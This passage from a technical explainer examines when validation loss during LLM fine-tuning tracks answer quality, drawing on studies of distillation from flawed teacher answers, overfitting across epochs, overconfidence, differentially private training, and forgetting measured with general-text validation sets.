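$$\mathbb{E}[L] = H(p_G) + \text{KL}(p_G \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first term is the generator's unpredictability, which the tuned model can't change. The second term is zero only when the model gives every answer, including false ones, the same probability as the generator does.

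Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the generator's answers contain the true rule on Medicare and 30% contain a false one. A model that copies this mix has an average loss of 0.61 nats at that point in the answer. A model that gives the true rule a probability of 99% and the false one 1% has a loss of 1.39. A developer choosing by validation loss would pick the first model, which gives the false rule in 30% of its answers.

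Early stopping can't detect these errors because the training and validation answers both contain them. Holding out every question about Medicare would keep the model from learning the false rule, but a correct answer would still score worse against the incorrect reference answers.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) works this out for a simplified case in which every answer is a number. Let $t_0$ be the true answer, $t$ the teacher's answer and $s$ the answer of the student model trained to imitate the teacher. For one question, the student's true error minus its imitation error is

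$$\tfrac12(t_0-s)^2-\tfrac12(t-s)^2=\tfrac12(t_0-t)^2+(t_0-t)(t-s)$$

When the student copies the teacher perfectly, $s=t$, so the imitation error is zero and the student's true error equals the teacher's. If the correct value is 10 and the teacher predicts 12, a student that also predicts 12 has an imitation error of zero and a true error of 2. A student that predicts 11 has a higher imitation error, 0.5, but a lower true error, also 0.5. The paper concludes that developers have to check the teacher's quality separately, because the imitation score can keep improving after the student has stopped getting closer to the truth.

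### Tracing the errors to the training answers

Hosen reports that all four errors were already in Gemini's training answers, though they match in type rather than wording. For example, the training answer about Medicare gave a period of 12 months, not six. Another error, about Harvard and the GRE (a test for graduate admissions), has no direct counterpart among the false training answers Hosen lists.

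He then had a model judge check 40 sampled training answers. The judge marked 28% to 40% of them, or about 11 to 16 answers, as containing a factual error. With such a small sample, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 55%. Even at 16%, roughly one in six answers would have trained the model on something false.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) gives separate evidence that this much bad data can do harm. The study varied the share of incorrect examples used to fine-tune GPT-4o. When only 10% of the examples were incorrect, the tuned models did much worse than the base model on both technical questions and safety. The comparison with Hosen's model is rough because the experiment used a different model and introduced the errors on purpose.

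Hosen concludes that the training data is enough to explain the drop in reliability. It may not be the only cause, because a model can also learn a confident style from its training answers and use it on questions it can't answer. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found this pattern in models trained on ChatGPT's answers. People rated these models well because their answers were fluent, confident and well organised, but the models were less factual than ChatGPT. Copying ChatGPT's errors can't fully explain why these models made more errors than ChatGPT did. Broad training on ChatGPT's answers also didn't improve their scores on a test of factual questions, and sometimes lowered them.

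The six-month Medicare rule fits both explanations. The tuned model may have learned the false rule and got the number wrong, or learned only that advice of this kind usually includes a waiting period.

Hosen has proposed, but not yet run, an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations. For each test question, he would find the most similar training answers and check whether they are true. If false data caused the errors, the tuned model should do worse than the base model mainly on questions whose closest training answers are false. If fine-tuning instead trained the model to answer confidently when it lacks the facts, it should also do worse on questions whose closest training answers are true.

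### Four errors and one judge

The source check found too few errors to settle much by itself. If four independent errors were equally likely to come from either model, all four would come from the same model an eighth of the time. Hosen also checked only prompts from the 18 on which the judge had scored the two models differently for accuracy. If both models made the same mistake, the judge would probably score them equally and the check would miss it. The base model's count of zero errors therefore applies only to the prompts he checked, not to all 50.

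The same family of models judged the answers and audited the training data, which adds further uncertainty. If the judge wrongly treats some kind of claim as false, it could both mark down the tuned model and overstate the errors in Gemini's answers. Hosen acknowledges this and gives more weight to the errors he confirmed against sources.

Model judges can also miss errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which researchers planted errors in answers, and the judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average, though newer judges may be better. The judges in that test did better with a reference answer to compare against, but a false reference could lead a judge to approve a false answer.

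Hosen trained only one model, once, so another run might have produced different errors. *A LoRA-Based Approach to Fine-Tuning LLMs for Educational Guidance in Resource-Constrained Settings* also changed between versions, which is another reason for caution. In the first version, Hosen reported 92% accuracy and said that the second phase of training used real consultations. The loss was reported to reach 0.48 in the first phase and then vary by less than 2%. A later abstract dropped the 92%, gave a final loss of 0.34 and described both phases as using the same synthetic conversations. In the fourth version, Hosen confirmed that all the data was synthetic and warned against using the model to advise students.

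These changes make the first version's figures hard to trust. The later findings are more credible, partly because they count against Hosen's own model and partly because he released the dataset, the models' answers and the judge's scores for others to check. For this one training run, there is fairly good evidence that the tuned model became less reliable, but weaker evidence of why.

### Different remedies for false and unfamiliar facts

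The remedy depends on whether the training answers are false or merely new to the model. Kaplan and colleagues showed that true but unfamiliar facts can make a model forget other facts, and that self-distillation can limit that loss. Self-distillation won't correct a false rule learned from the training data, so the developer has to correct or remove the rule before training.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes keeping false facts out of synthetic data by basing every fact the model should memorise on a real Wikipedia passage. Its training examples also teach the model to be less specific when it is unsure, for instance by giving a century instead of a wrong date. For study-abroad advice, the source passages would have to come from current government and university pages.

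A developer who already has synthetic data can check a random sample against such sources. If the true share of wrong answers is $e$, the chance of finding no wrong answers in a sample of $n$ is $(1-e)^n$. If a sample of 40 has no errors, the true share could still be up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 answers with no errors. This assumes that the checker catches every error, so a model that judges answers without consulting the sources isn't enough.

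The developer has to correct the test references as well as the training answers. In the hypothetical Medicare example, a model retrained on corrected answers would state the true rule almost every time, but its loss on the old references would rise from 0.61 to 1.39. A developer who corrected only the training set might conclude that the corrections had made the model worse.

Accurate training data doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. In *Using Custom Data to Train and Evaluate Chatbots with Existing AI Tools*, Chhetri (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model with LoRA on 520 questions and answers drawn from the pages and policies of Weber State University in Utah. He reviewed 30 of the model's answers and judged that half contained hallucinations. A system with retrieval hallucinated in two of 30.

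That comparison favoured the retrieval system, which used a larger language model and could search the documents behind the test questions, which the tuned model had never seen. The retrieval system also declined to answer 17 of the 44 questions that had an answer, which would have helped it avoid errors. Chhetri was the only reviewer and didn't test the untuned model, so we can't tell from his results whether fine-tuning made hallucination more or less common. The tuned model needed the held-out documents in its training data or its prompt, because checking the training answers more carefully would not have supplied the facts in them.

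## When validation loss predicts quality and when a second measure is needed

If the reference answers are sound and the training runs are similar, a lower validation loss usually means better answers to the same kind of question. The loss is a less reliable guide when the runs use different models or numbers of epochs, or when users ask questions unlike those in the validation set. It also reveals little about general ability. To try to measure that, two legal projects also tracked the loss on ordinary text. This can detect some forgetting, but a model can lose an ability without any visible change in the average loss.

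### Lower loss and better answers

Some of the best evidence that validation loss predicts quality comes from O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They work at Baseten, which trains and runs AI models for businesses, and they used data from four customers' tasks, labelled security, leasing, support and docs. They tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each task, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. For each combination of model, task and method, they varied only the learning rate and batch size, for a total of 224 runs. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples.

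Each tuned model then answered 200 test questions, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers by rules that Baseten had developed with the customer. For leasing, the grade was the share of answers that passed a check for critical errors. The researchers compared the grades with the loss using Spearman correlation, which is −1 if runs with lower loss always have better grades and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation ranged from −0.38 for Qwen with full fine-tuning to −0.88 for Qwen with LoRA. A developer can therefore reasonably use loss to choose a learning rate for one model and one task.

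The relation between validation loss and quality was weakest where the losses were close together, so small differences in loss are best treated as ties. The eight runs with full fine-tuning of Qwen on leasing and on support had similar losses, and the correlation between loss and quality was slightly positive, at 0.13.

The quality of the references probably explains much of the success. To build the data, a model drafted an answer, an evaluator graded it and explained any failure, and the model revised the draft until it passed. Predicting such answers well means predicting answers that the judge grades highly. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is therefore not independent of the training data. Many of the study-abroad adviser's reference answers were false, so predicting them well did not mean predicting good answers. O'Neill and colleagues also measured the loss on the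 same 200 questions as the grades, which may have made the match closer than it would be with a separate validation set.

The relation did not hold across model families. Before any tuning, the correlation across nine Qwen and Llama models together was only −0.35, although it was negative on every task within each family. On some tasks, a Llama model had a lower loss but a worse grade than a Qwen model of similar size. This may be partly because the two families divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a whole answer the same probability, with a total loss of 40 nats. If one splits the answer into 40 tokens and the other into 50, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, although neither predicts the answer better.

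For each family, the choice of dataset accounted for more than half of the variation in final loss, while the learning rate and batch size together accounted for very little. A loss that is low for one dataset may therefore be high for another, so the developer of the housing-law model can't judge a loss of 0.44 by comparing it with someone else's loss on a different dataset.

None of these grades measured general ability or counted invented citations.

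### When the loss rises but the answers hold up

O'Neill and colleagues also trained models for one, two, four and eight epochs. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs in every case, then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The models were overfitting by the usual definition, yet the judge graded their answers after eight epochs at least as highly as before.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar pattern in models trained from scratch on a small amount of text repeated many times. They trained one ordinary next-token model with a billion parameters for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving after its validation loss began to rise.

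Multiple-choice scores depend on which option the model finds most probable, not on how probable that option is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss on the right option rises from 2.0 early in training to 2.6 later, while the average loss on the wrong options rises from 2.5 to 3.6. The gap between them has doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, even though the loss on the right option has risen. Ni and colleagues measured the losses on right and wrong options and found this pattern, with the gap still growing after validation loss began to rise.

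They suggest that repeated text makes a model too confident about some passages, so its loss is high whenever the validation text differs. In written answers, they expect much of this loss to come from tokens that hardly matter, such as those that decide between "must" and "is required to" in legal advice. This explanation would fit the Baseten result, though nobody has tested whether it is the cause.

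A rising loss isn't necessarily harmless. Ni and colleagues say that ability eventually declines, usually long after the loss begins to rise. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, long training on unfamiliar facts made a model forget facts it already knew, which a judge who looks only at the new task wouldn't notice.

The Baseten models also lost some of their ability to follow instructions. Besides the four tasks, the researchers used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer. The untuned 8B models scored about 78%. After full fine-tuning on the support task, Qwen3-8B scored 73% at two epochs and 34% at eight. A developer who relied on the judge might have kept the eight-epoch version. One who relied on validation loss would have stopped at two epochs and preserved far more of this ability, but only by luck, since the loss did not measure it.

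### The price of a confident mistake

Confidence can also make the loss rank models in the wrong order on unfamiliar inputs. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, as 11010 does. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits, saved a copy every 100 updates, and tested each copy on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits.

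On the short strings, log-perplexity (the average loss) and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so the version with the lower loss was nearly always more accurate. On the long strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst losses and was also one of the most confident.

The reason is the shape of the logarithm. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction $a$ of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$. Its average loss is

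$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

When $c$ rises from 0.60 to 0.99, each right answer saves about 0.5 nats, but each wrong one costs an extra 3.7. These constructed cases show what can happen:

| Model | Accuracy | Probability given to its answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 0.63 |
| B | 80% | 99% | 0.93 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 0.55 |
| D | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |

B is more accurate than A but has a higher loss, and would need to be right about 86% of the time to match A's loss. C is more accurate than D but also has a higher loss, because it assigns its answers much lower probabilities than its accuracy justifies.

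Penalising B is reasonable because it assigns 99% probability to answers that are wrong a fifth of the time, so a developer couldn't use its confidence to decide when it should answer "I don't know". But if the product always prints the model's most probable answer, the user gets more right answers from B than from A.

The experiment used one small network to count bits, a very different task from answering questions about tenancy law. But the arithmetic applies to any model scored by cross-entropy. Fine-tuning can make a model very confident about the form of an answer, and its users will ask about problems that the training questions never covered. On those problems, the version with the lowest validation loss may not give the most correct answers. The developer needs to test the model on some questions from outside the training source and mark its answers for correctness.

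### Fluent text and false facts

A model can also get better at predicting text without getting its facts right. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied differentially private training, which is meant for confidential data such as medical records or a law firm's client letters. It limits how far any one example can change the model and adds random noise to each update, so the model is unlikely to reveal what a particular document contained.

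The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model whose original training data ends in 2020, on more than 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then asked it to write articles on topics from the fine-tuning data, including AI products that didn't exist in 2020. Software split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the Wikipedia article on the same topic.

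| Version | Supported claims, AI topics | Supported claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, stricter | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The training loss fell steadily even in the strictest version, but that version was no more accurate on AI topics than the untuned model. Both private models described AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google, as a video game, and one repeatedly attributed it to a made-up company, Black Hole Interactive. The ordinary model correctly identified AlphaEvolve as an AI model but was wrong about what it does.

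Ramesh and colleagues also compared accuracy with the perplexity of the articles the models wrote. On the science topics, the privately tuned model's articles often had lower perplexity, but the ordinary model got more facts right. This shows that fluent text can be false. Because the comparison didn't use perplexity on held-out text, it doesn't test whether the less accurate model would also have had the lower validation loss.

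The same mechanism probably affects both measures. Thousands of articles share the same phrasing, so a model can learn it even when each article has little influence. Noise can more easily obscure a fact that appears in only one or two articles, and the researchers found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it at all. The noise also spread the model's predicted probabilities over more tokens. For subjects in GPT-J's original training data, the leading candidates stayed largely the same and accuracy hardly changed, but for new subjects, more of the probability went to wrong answers.

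A section number that appears in only one training answer is similar to the rare facts, so a model trained privately on a firm's client letters may learn the firm's style but few of its citations. The gaps in the table are fairly small, and software did most of the checking, but among the better articles, human readers also found more false claims in those from the private model.

### Equal loss, unequal general ability

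The most informative comparison for general ability in the Baseten work comes from a single extra run. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs with their usual gradually decreasing learning rate, then again with a constant rate.

| Learning rate | Validation loss | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually lowered | 0.14 | 39% |
| Held constant | 0.13 | 15% |

The run with the slightly lower loss followed instructions less than half as often as the other run, and its answers on the support task were also worse. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with experiments by Rofin and colleagues, in which models with the same training loss had forgotten different amounts depending on the learning rate.

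Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, had a similar effect. Validation loss was at most 0.012 nats lower with Muon, a newer optimiser, than with AdamW, the standard one, and the judge's assessments showed no clear difference on the tasks. Yet the models trained with Muon scored higher on IFEval for all four datasets, by about nine points on average. The losses gave little reason to expect a difference of that size.

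The researchers also tested each tuned model on the other customers' tasks and found declines there as well as on IFEval. Average scores on those tasks were between 0.05 and 0.44 lower than the untuned models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. A validation set drawn only from the support task can't measure these declines, so the developer also needs a measure from outside that task.

### Ordinary text as a second validation set

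The easiest measure to add is a second validation loss, computed on general text that the developer never trains on. An early legal example is *InSaAF* (Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether models apply Indian criminal law consistently to people from different social groups. The paper used LoRA to tune two early Llama models with seven billion parameters. Each prompt gave a section of the Indian Penal Code, a person and an action, and asked whether the section applied. In one example, a Marathi man called Prabodh has planted a tree in a garden, and the model must say whether the murder section applies.

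Tripathi and colleagues tracked the models' loss on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and stopped tuning roughly when that loss began to rise, to protect the models' ordinary English. This differs from normal early stopping because the Penn Treebank is unrelated to the task. In effect, they used $L_{\text{general}}$ to decide when to stop minimising $L_{\text{domain}}$.

They judged the result by a legal safety score, the harmonic mean of the F1 score for right answers and the share of cases in which the model gave the same answer whatever the person's identity. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. The untuned Llama 2 scored close to zero because it answered "no" to everything, which made it perfectly consistent but useless. Tuning raised the score for both models.

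That result shows the models learned the task, but it doesn't show that the stopping rule worked. The study reports no comparison with a run that ignored the Treebank loss, and no before-and-after test of other abilities. The rule could also fail because a model trained on thousands of yes-or-no questions might start answering every question with one word, yet still predict the next word of an English sentence about as well as before.

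### Chinese Wikipedia and the order of training

In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used general text to choose how to arrange their training data. LegalOne is a family of models for Chinese law, and the experiment concerned an early stage in which a model is trained on large amounts of legal text before it is trained to answer questions. The researchers used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model, and ten billion tokens of legal text, which they sorted by the base model's perplexity: three billion tokens at 5 or below, four billion between 5 and 15, and three billion above 15. Every 100 updates, they measured the loss on Chinese Wikipedia, which stood in for the model's unpublished original training data.

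They compared four arrangements of the same text:

| Arrangement | Order of the legal text |
|---|---|
| Constant mixture | All three groups together throughout |
| Ascending | Easiest group first, hardest last |
| Descending | Hardest group first, easiest last |
| Two-stage | Only easy text for the first 10%, then a mixture |

All four used the same number of tokens from each group over a full run, so any difference in forgetting came from the order of the text, including which text came while the learning rate was high.

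The training loss fell consistently, but the loss on Wikipedia sometimes rose sharply, which a developer who watched only the training loss would have missed. Training on only the hardest text caused forgetting that Li and colleagues describe as irreversible. The Wikipedia loss was also unstable in the first 10% of training, when the learning rate was rising.

Their explanation adds a second term to the approximation used earlier for the effect of one update:

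$$\Delta L_{\text{general}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{general}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient on the training text and $H$ describes how the slope of the general loss changes as the weights move. Unfamiliar text tends to produce updates that work against general performance, so the first term raises the general loss. Unfamiliar text can also make the second term large, and because that term grows with the square of the learning rate, the damage is greatest when the text is unfamiliar and the learning rate is high.

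The researchers responded by tying the choice of text to the learning rate. If $\alpha$ is the current rate as a fraction of its peak, the share of training text drawn from the easiest group is

$$p_{\text{easy}} = \frac{0.2\,e^{5(1-\alpha)}}{0.2\,e^{5(1-\alpha)} + 0.8}$$

At the start of training, about 97% of the text is easy. That share falls to 75% when the learning rate is halfway to its peak, then reaches 20% at the peak and stays there. The training mix for the full models also included general text, with four parts for every six of legal text.

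This is better evidence for a second validation loss than the Indian study provides, because the loss distinguished between arrangements that training loss did not. But it comes from a model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on billions of tokens, which is very different from tuning on a few thousand answers. The early instability also shows a weakness in stopping at the first rise, which could end a run during the warm-up, before the model had learned much law.

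### What the loss on general text can miss

A second validation loss is also an average over tokens, so it can stay low when the model has lost an ability, just as the first stayed low despite a wrong citation. Suppose the general text has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 are the answers to sums.

| | 9,950 prose tokens | 50 tokens in results of sums | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.991 |
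| After tuning | 1.99 | 2.20 | 1.991 |

The model's typical probability for a correct digit has fallen from 82% to 11%, but a tiny improvement on the prose cancels this out in the validation loss. Wikipedia articles and the Treebank's newspaper stories contain few worked sums, so a developer using either would face a similar situation.

Veličković and colleagues prove a more extreme version. For a broad class of transformers, if a model confidently copies strings of every length that follow some pattern, then at every large enough length there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same average loss. They tested this on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, using long rows of 0s and the same rows with a 1 at the end. As the rows got longer, the two losses moved closer together, while the model's chance of copying the final 1 collapsed. The results were noisy, but the trend was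 clear.

Validation loss can also miss failures because it is measured with teacher forcing, so the model never has to decide what a user wants. A model that has stopped reasoning before it answers, or that gives general advice when a tenant asks for a total, could have as low a validation loss as before. This matters because tests that require a written response tend to show the largest drops in performance after fine-tuning.

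A rise in loss can also be a false alarm. A model tuned to write short, plain answers to tenants may assign lower probability to encyclopedia prose, which raises its loss on that text even if it has retained all its knowledge. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, losses rose while test scores kept improving, so a small increase isn't proof of harm.

The text a developer uses to measure loss also determines which lost abilities they can detect. Li and colleagues gave advanced coding a low priority because their models were for legal work, and loss on Wikipedia text would be a poor measure of how much coding ability they gave up. Giving up some coding ability may be sensible for a legal model, but it would be less sensible to give up arithmetic, which tenants need.

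### Validation text for particular abilities

One improvement is to replace the single block of general text with several small sets, each testing an ability the product needs, and to report the loss on each set separately. For the housing-law model, one set could contain worked totals of missed rent, another instructions with a required format, and a third questions about provisions that the base model already cites correctly. The third set would test for the interference between similar facts that Kaplan and colleagues found.

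Within each set, the developer should score only the tokens that depend on the ability, such as the digits of a citation or of the total in a worked sum. The total must not appear earlier in the example, because the model could copy it.

These sets would still use teacher forcing, so the developer also needs to have the model write complete answers. Giving a hundred arrears problems to the base model and each candidate version would reveal a fall from 90 right answers to 70. It would also reveal a model that can still add but no longer does so in its answers. A fall from 90 to 87 could easily be chance, and reliably detecting a drop that small would take many more problems.

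A developer can compute the loss on a few hundred short examples quickly enough to repeat it throughout training, and a sudden rise can help the developer find which part of a run to examine. Generating and marking full answers takes longer, so it makes sense to do that only for the few versions the developer might release. Those versions should include some from before the legal validation loss reached its lowest point, because an earlier one may be slightly less accurate on tenancy questions but keep much more of the base model's ability at arithmetic.
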